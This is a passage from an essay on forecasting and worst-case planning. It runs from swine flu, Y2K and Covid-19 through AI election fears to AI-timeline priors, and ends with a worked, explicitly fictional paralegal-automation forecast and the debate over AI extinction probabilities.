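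Hine's (2010) review for the British governments, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, counted 457 known deaths by March 18, 2010. By then many people remembered the worst-case figure of 65,000 deaths as a failed prediction. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* called the warnings far too pessimistic, judging them as if they were forecasts. Hine points out that planning assumptions describe what organizations should be ready for and don't necessarily predict how a pandemic will develop.

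Officials lowered the worst case to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Hine found that once the first wave had provided enough data, modelers forecast the second wave very accurately. The government never used those forecasts publicly because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions, so the public heard the worst case but not what the government's own scientists expected.

The response cost £1.2 billion. Williams (2010) reported in the magazine *Public Finance* that about £655 million of that was spent preparing for a pandemic, on items such as vaccine deals, antiviral drugs and masks. Hine judged the response proportionate and effective, and the preparations good value given how many lives a vaccine could save in a severe pandemic. But she also found that officials who lack information in an emergency tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. She wanted ministers to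 choose deliberately between that approach and planning for the most likely outcome, while watching events closely and changing course if necessary.

Whether a government should plan for the worst case depends on how quickly it can change its response. It can print more leaflets in a week, but it has to order vaccines months before it knows how many it will need. It can reduce the cost of ordering too many by negotiating a break clause, which lets it cancel the contract. The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response* describes a vaccine contract that had no break clause.

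The 65,000 was much lower than the worst case in Britain's general pandemic plans, which was about 750,000 deaths. That figure assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of them would die. A planning text released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) says it is relatively unlikely that both rates would be so high at once and that combining them can be misleading, but it still recommends 750,000 for national planning. Hine didn't propose a different figure, but she thought ministers should decide whether to pay for enough capacity to cope with the full worst case.

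Planning for an extreme event doesn't guarantee readiness for a different one. The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had concentrated on influenza and on coping with illness and deaths, and had given too little thought to stopping a new disease from spreading. The scenario of 750,000 deaths made their plan look demanding, but they had considered too few kinds of pandemic.

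### When nothing happens, and when the warnings are too mild

People often cite the Year 2000 computer problem as another false alarm. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting such programs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger.

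New Year's Day in 2000 could have been quiet because the Y2K danger was small, or because it was large and the repairs worked. Some uncorrected errors did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States lost information from some of its spy satellites for several days. These cases show that the fault was real, but we can't tell from them how much damage it would have done if nobody had fixed it.

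A better test of whether the Y2K repairs were needed is to compare countries that prepared a lot with countries that prepared little. Skeptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent less and also had few problems. That is evidence that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, but those countries also depended less on old software and could use corrections that others had already paid for. The repairs likely prevented a good deal of disruption, though probably not the collapse some people feared.

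Prevention explains much less of the gap in the swine flu case. Britain began vaccinating on October 21, when the second wave was well under way, and Hine found that the virus was milder than planners had feared. A claim that precautions produced a good outcome needs evidence that they came early enough and reached enough people.

Experts can also be too optimistic about a disaster that has already begun. In mid-March 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked a panel of infectious disease experts how many Covid-19 cases the United States would have reported by March 29. The panel's combined forecast was well under 30,000, and the actual number was more than 120,000. Reported cases had been doubling in less than three days, partly because laboratories were testing many more people. The experts knew about exponential growth, but even a two-week forecast could be several times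 too low if they underestimated its speed or expected it to slow.

Longer forecasts had the same problem. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. Each person predicted four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that was meant to have a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average, but the experts' ranges contained only 1.8, and the public did worse. The experts substantially underestimated the pandemic.

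These failures don't justify raising every forecast of harm. Swine flu and Covid-19 were both new viruses with unreliable early data, and doubling the official estimate would have improved the forecasts for Covid-19 but worsened them for swine flu. In both cases forecasters needed to give wider ranges and revise them quickly.

### Deepfakes, doom headlines and a stock market scare

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) would mislead voters on a huge scale. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The same month, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The ranking measured severity, not how likely AI was to change an election result.

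Researchers found little sign that AI-generated disinformation damaged the 2024 elections they studied. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year.

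Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Some candidates, for instance, used AI to translate their speeches. Many of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI. These findings suggest that deepfakes added little because misinformation was already plentiful and people mostly accepted what fitted their existing views. If that is right, precautions against deepfakes deserve only part of the credit for their small effect. But researchers can easily miss fakes sent in private messages.

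The tools have improved since then, and some fakes have spread widely. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won easily. Chatbots that argue for a candidate look more worrying. *Nature* published experiments in December 2025 in which people talked with such chatbots. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The participants had agreed to these conversations, which most voters might avoid. Still, anyone who prepared only for fake videos would have overlooked the possibility of persuasion by chatbots.

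Talk of human extinction from AI may not distract the public from harms that AI is causing now, such as bias and misinformation, though critics often complain that it does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 paper with three experiments on 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present ones. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

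This is good evidence against distraction, at least in the short term. We can't judge from it whether the increase was justified, because nobody knows the correct level of concern. The participants also read only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, whereas readers of a long scenario such as "AI 2027" may think about it for months.

Financial markets may react to such stories too. In February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, published a fictional look back from June 2028, in which AI had pushed American unemployment above 10% and stock prices had collapsed. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day, shares in several software, payment and delivery companies fell sharply, and news reports linked the fall to the scenario. But investors were also reacting to new tariffs and to an announcement by Anthropic about modernizing old software,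 so nobody can say how much of the fall the scenario caused.

Even a large market reaction can be rational. If a scenario raises investors' estimate of the chance that a company will lose 80% of its value from 2% to 7%, the share price should fall by about 4%, and investors can still think the scenario very unlikely. A market fall may therefore show that some investors hadn't considered the possibility before, but it doesn't show that they took the story as a forecast.

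### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 2002 article, "Probability Neglect", that when an outcome provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and almost ignore how likely it is. A person may correctly estimate a risk at one in a million and still demand as much protection as if it were one in a thousand.

Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people said how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock.

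| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid an electric shock. Some of the difference may arise because people find it hard to put a price on pain, and the shock was hypothetical. But the pattern fits many public reactions to frightening risks, and governments that respond to those reactions can spend heavily on a vivid danger while neglecting a less vivid one that kills more people.

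Sunstein notes that people may also worry too little, treating a small risk as if it were zero, and that they may do so more readily when nothing about the risk is vivid. His later work defends planning for worst cases under some conditions, especially when the outcome would be catastrophic, nobody can estimate its probability, and avoiding it would require giving up relatively little. He objects to considering only one danger when choosing precautions, because the precautions can have worst cases of their own. Delaying a medical AI system, for instance, may prevent some errors but allow other patients to die of illnesses the system would have detected.

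### Why plans can give bad outcomes extra weight

Sarma and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake to probability neglect: anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They argue that planners should prepare for plausible AI scenarios with serious consequences, especially those nobody has prepared for, without waiting for experts to agree on probabilities. Tools built for a hard case often help in easier ones. For example, an agency that can respond to a sudden jump in AI's hacking ability can probably also cope with gradual improvement.

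That argument is strongest for flexible preparations, such as training staff or deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a new plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering assumptions of slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. The argument is weaker for expensive preparations that are useful in only one scenario. Planners can imagine far more disasters than they can prepare for, so they need at least rough probabilities to choose among them. Britain's influenza plans also show that officials can grow comfortable with a severe scenario if they have rehearsed it for years and stopped considering others.

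Planners can give a bad outcome extra weight because they care about its cost, and being wrong in one direction often costs more than being wrong in the other. Suppose someone has to be ready for an AI milestone. Each year of being ready too early costs a, and each year of being ready too late costs b. The cheapest date to aim for is the one by which the milestone has a probability of

a / (a + b)

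In a hypothetical forecast, the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2050. A regulator might think that having rules too late is nine times as bad as having them too early. With a at 1 and b at 9, the formula gives 10%, so the regulator should aim to be ready by 2030. An electricity company building power stations for the new demand might think that being too early is nine times as bad as being too late, because idle stations could bankrupt it. The formula then gives 90%, so the company should aim for 2050. Both are acting sensibly on the same forecast, and neither has to believe that the milestone is likely to arrive on its target date.

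Now suppose the forecaster worries about people being caught unprepared and reports every date three years early. The regulator adds its own margin to a forecast that already includes one, and aims for 2027. The electricity company aims for 2047, three years too soon, and being early is the most harmful mistake it could make. Neither can correct the error unless the forecaster tells them about the adjustment. The forecaster should also expect a worse Brier score.

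## Combining the evidence into one forecast

A forecaster who has studied base rates, trend lines, test scores and scenarios still has to combine them into one set of probabilities. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might ask when AI will do half of the work that filled American paralegals' hours that year, such as legal research and drafting documents for lawyers. A yearly survey of law firms measures AI's share of that work. The survey and all the numbers about paralegals are fictional.

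### Starting with almost no evidence

Suppose the forecaster knows only that AI research began in 1956 and that, 70 years later, AI still doesn't do half of paralegals' work. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something could have happened in each of n years and never did, the chance that it happens next year is

1/(n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without it. After 70 real years without the event, the chance that it happens is 1 in 72 in the next year and 12% within the next ten.

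Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found that this rule's early forecasts for AGI are far too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The forecast also depends on the unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose f, the chance of success in the first year. In its simplest form, the chance for the next year is

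1/(n + 1/f)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is m/(n + 1/f + m − 1). If f is 1/300, the forecaster is adding 300 imaginary years with one success among them. With n at 70, the chance over the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. If f is 1/100, it is 10/179, or 5.6%. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2.

The 70 years of failure matter much less in Davidson's version. With f at 1/300, they lower the yearly chance only to 1/370, because someone who expected a wait of centuries learns little from the first 70 years. The result therefore depends mostly on f, which has to come from a reference class. One of Davidson's classes contains 11 ambitious technologies that researchers took a median of 75 years to develop. That median corresponds to an f of 1/76, but the list leaves out projects that never succeeded. Davidson preferred values between 1/1000 and 1/100 for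 AGI and called all the arguments for them fairly weak.

Davidson also measured effort by researchers' work and by computing power instead of by years. Both have grown quickly, so the coming decade adds more relative to past effort than it does when effort is measured in years. The central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% using years, 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power.

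A commenter on the guide *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" of AGI isn't a definite event and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to describe how probability spreads over the total effort required. For example, a first-trial probability (f) of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years. A forecaster can judge whether that is reasonable without believing in yearly trials, though the judgment will still be rough.

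The more serious limitation is that the rule uses so little evidence. It gives the same answer whether AI did 1% or 45% of paralegals' work in 2026. Davidson acknowledges that it leaves out how close researchers are to the goal and how fast they are approaching it. If the survey shows that AI's share rose from 2% to 4% in the past year, that one comparison is stronger evidence than the 70 years of failure. Doubling every year would take the share past half in less than four years, although we can't tell from early growth where it will level off. The rule is most useful when nobody can measure progress towards the goal.

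### Three possible worlds

Since the survey can't show how long the growth will last, the forecaster describes three scenarios. In the slow scenario, lawyers keep checking everything AI produces because they are liable for its mistakes. In the middle scenario, firms gradually hand over research and filing. In the fast scenario, new firms built around AI take much of the work from older ones.

The wait in each world follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The forecaster gives each curve a standard deviation of 0.6, so the wait has about a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of 1.8 of the median. In the middle world, that range is about 4 to 15 years.

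| Fictional forecast | Slow | Middle | Fast | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 40% | 40% | 20% | |
| Median wait | 20 years | 8 years | 3 years | About 10 years |
| Chance within 2 years | Under 0.1% | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance within 5 years | 1% | 22% | 80% | 25% |
| Chance within 10 years | 12% | 65% | 98% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 94% | Over 99% | 77% |

The combined chance for five years is 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 22% + 0.2 × 80%, or about 25%. Someone who considers only the fast world would say 80%, or 1% if they consider only the slow one. Their reasoning about that world could be correct, but they mistakenly give it all the weight, which is easy to do after reading one detailed scenario.

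The forecaster has to average the probabilities, because averaging the dates gives a different answer. The weighted average of the three medians is 11.8 years. A single curve with that median and the same spread gives only an 8% chance within five years, because it leaves out the possibility that we are in the fast world.

The weights are judgments, so the forecaster should check how much the forecast changes when they change. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the fast world, five from each of the other two, raises the five-year chance from 25% to 32%. The forecaster should also consider that AI may never do half of this work. Giving that possibility a weight of 10% and shrinking the other weights in proportion lowers the five-year chance from 25% to 23%.

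Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, for economic forecasts in each case, and for overall forecasts. According to Futurism, economists on average gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. Asking for both kinds of forecast lets researchers check that they are consistent, because the overall probability of an event should equal the average of its probabilities in the three cases, weighted by the chance of each case.

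Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected capabilities to improve at different speeds. The three worlds for paralegals therefore differ in how law firms respond, since defining them only by test scores would leave most of the question unanswered.

### Updating the weights

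Suppose researchers give AI agents to randomly chosen teams of paralegals and measure how long a week's work takes. Before seeing the result, the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will halve the time if the fast world is real, and a 20% chance if either of the other two is. In the trial, AI does halve the time.

Bayes' rule multiplies each world's weight by the probability of the evidence in that world, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Only the ratios of these probabilities matter, and this evidence is three times as likely in the fast world as in the others. The weights of 40, 40 and 20 therefore become 40, 40 and 60, which rescale to 29%, 29% and 43%. The five-year chance rises from 25% to 41%.

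If the trial had found a smaller effect, the same calculation would have lowered the chance to 19%. Before the trial, the probability of the large effect was 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 28%. The forecast therefore had a 28% chance of rising to 41% and a 72% chance of falling to 19%. Weighted by their probabilities, those two results average 25%, which was the original forecast.

This holds for any consistent forecaster, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. People who expect next year's news to make them raise their forecast should raise it now. But upward and downward revisions needn't be equally common. In the example, nearly three results in four lower the forecast, but the rarer increase is larger. A few small revisions in the same direction are therefore normal. A long run of large ones, like those in the International Energy Agency's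 solar projections, suggests that the forecaster is adjusting too little each time. The AI Futures Project's revisions, by contrast, changed direction. In 2025 its dates moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier.

The passing of time is also evidence. If two years go by with no other news and AI still does less than half the work, the weight on the fast world falls from 20% to 16%, and the chance of AI reaching half by the original five-year deadline falls from 25% to 21%.

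New evidence should also narrow a forecast on average, but some evidence can widen it. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said a year of data could easily increase its uncertainty, especially if progress looked slower than expected.

### Indicators that move together

Suppose a second result is a record score on a test of legal reasoning, which the forecaster thinks is also three times as likely in the fast world. If the two results were independent, the forecaster could multiply the ratios to get nine, and the five-year chance would rise to 59%.

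The two results probably aren't independent. The trial and the test may have used the same new model, and a model that halves the time for a week's legal work will usually do well on a legal test in any of the worlds. The forecaster should therefore estimate how likely the second result is in each world, given the first. If the estimates are 90% in the fast world and 75% in the others, the second result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the forecast from 41% to 45%.

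The same problem affects forecasts about AI in general. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier AGI dates a highly robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. People who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build models also read much of the same news, so agreement among the three methods may provide little more evidence than one method alone.

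### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

After a surprising result, forecasters can easily convince themselves that they expected it. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what to look for and how likely it is in each world. The table does this separately for three possible observations by the end of 2027. It ignores the small amount of evidence that the passing of the year would itself provide.

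| Fictional observation | Chance in slow, middle and fast worlds | Five-year chance if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of paralegals' work passes 10% | 5%, 25%, 70% | 52% | 16% |
| AI halves the time for a week's work in a trial | 20%, 20%, 60% | 41% | 19% |
| A new model sets a record on a legal test | 80%, 90%, 95% | 27% | 13% |

A record score would attract attention but hardly change the forecast, because the forecaster expects one in all three worlds. The lack of a record would change it more. The best observation to watch is AI's share of the work, because it is expected to differ greatly across the three worlds and is closest to what the forecaster is trying to predict.

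### What makes forecasts more accurate

The forecaster can also improve the numbers that go into this calculation, most easily by averaging several people's probabilities. If one person gives an event 10% and another gives it 50%, their average is 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.13 and the 30% forecast scores 0.09. Either way, the 30% forecast scores 0.04 better than the two people do on average, and this difference is the variance of their forecasts.

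Averaging forecasts guarantees a result that beats a typical member of the group, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares, and it may not beat the best member or a simple trend line. The median forecast in the 2022 tournament, for example, didn't beat the trend.

Training also helps. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested it in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They randomly assigned volunteers to three groups in a competition that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011. One group spent about 45 minutes learning to use reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Another learned to work through scenarios, and the third had no training. The researchers also compared people working alone with people working in teams.

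The probability training helped somewhat more than the scenario training, and teams beat people working alone. For forecasts made in the first week of a question, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.44, people with probability training scored 0.40, and trained people in teams scored 0.35. On this version of the scale, always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The improvement was modest, but it lasted the whole year after less than an hour of training.

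In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. These superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone (lower is better). They also revised more often, making nearly eight forecasts per question, compared with fewer than two in ordinary teams. Because they were already the best forecasters, the result can't show how much they gained from revising often or from working together.

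Even good forecasters were sometimes unlucky. One question was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and trained teams scored worse than untrained individuals on that question.

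The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so these results tell us more about forecasting next quarter's AI news than about making a ten-year forecast about paralegals. Forecasters may also need feedback on AI itself. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

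People can also improve a forecast on their own by considering the opposite. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions when they had to write down a reason they might be wrong. Writing down reasons they might be right made little difference. A forecaster who favors the fast world could imagine that it is 2031 and AI does only 8% of paralegals' work, then explain why. Someone who favors the slow world could explain how AI passed 50% in 2028. Two or three reasons are enough, since people who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that they were right.

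### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who forecast that AI will spread slowly, think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a sound basis for such estimates. No past event is similar enough to serve as a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

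Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't settle who is right, because it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions for Brier scores to show reliably which is better. The number is that large partly because of this setup. If both answered the same thousand or so questions about events with a chance below 1%, the better forecaster would usually get the better score. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction, so in practice track records still can't settle the disagreement. The tournament also supports this conclusion, since accuracy on the settled questions had almost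 no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can legitimately restrict what people do only if it gives them reasons they could accept. In their view, a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason, even when it is stated as a percentage.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that assigning probabilities to such events can still be useful for policy. Hickman works at Metaculus, which publishes forecasts of this kind. Hickman argues that stating beliefs as probabilities complements scenario planning and makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. The accountability argument is convincing for AI progress over the next few years but much less so for extinction, because the track record would come too late.

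Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but the same uncertainty is a reason to choose policies that also help if the risk is high. Every decision about a precaution implies some view of whether the risk is large enough to justify it, even if nobody states a probability.

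Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between the two, that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but analysts can express uncertainty in ways other than a single probability. In the paralegal example, a forecaster who can only narrow the weight for the fast world to between 10% and 40% could report a five-year chance of 18% to 39%. That range may still be enough for a decision if the best choice is the same at both ends.

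The objection applies much less to the paralegal forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because these events aren't unique and forecasters can build a track record on them. But they worry about badly chosen milestones, such as exam scores, which are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. A yearly survey of who does the work largely avoids that problem.

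### Scenarios with reassessment triggers

Planners can make some decisions without agreeing on a probability, and Sarma and colleagues advise them to rely on scenarios and on triggers for reconsidering their plans. They consider specific AGI dates and economic forecasts unreliable signals, and trends in computing power and investment more robust ones. They also want forecasts that compare what happens under different policies, because officials who know that an event has a 20% chance still don't know whether a policy would change that chance.

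The evidence needed to trigger a policy depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem even before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured effects on jobs, but governments need years to set up the programs. On this view, the paralegal survey is a suitable trigger for paying out retraining money, but governments would need to create the retraining program earlier.

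Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. They want a trigger to start a review instead, but officials can use a review to explain away each milestone.

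Probabilities make that harder and also help with choosing the triggers. Suppose a college would close its paralegal course if the five-year chance passed 50%, a threshold that depends on how bad it would be to close too early or too late. Of the three observations in the table, only a rise in AI's share of the work above 10% would by itself push the forecast above 50%, so that is the trigger to write into the plan. If the share passes 10%, the college can still keep the course open, but it has to explain which of the numbers it wrote down in 2026 was wrong.
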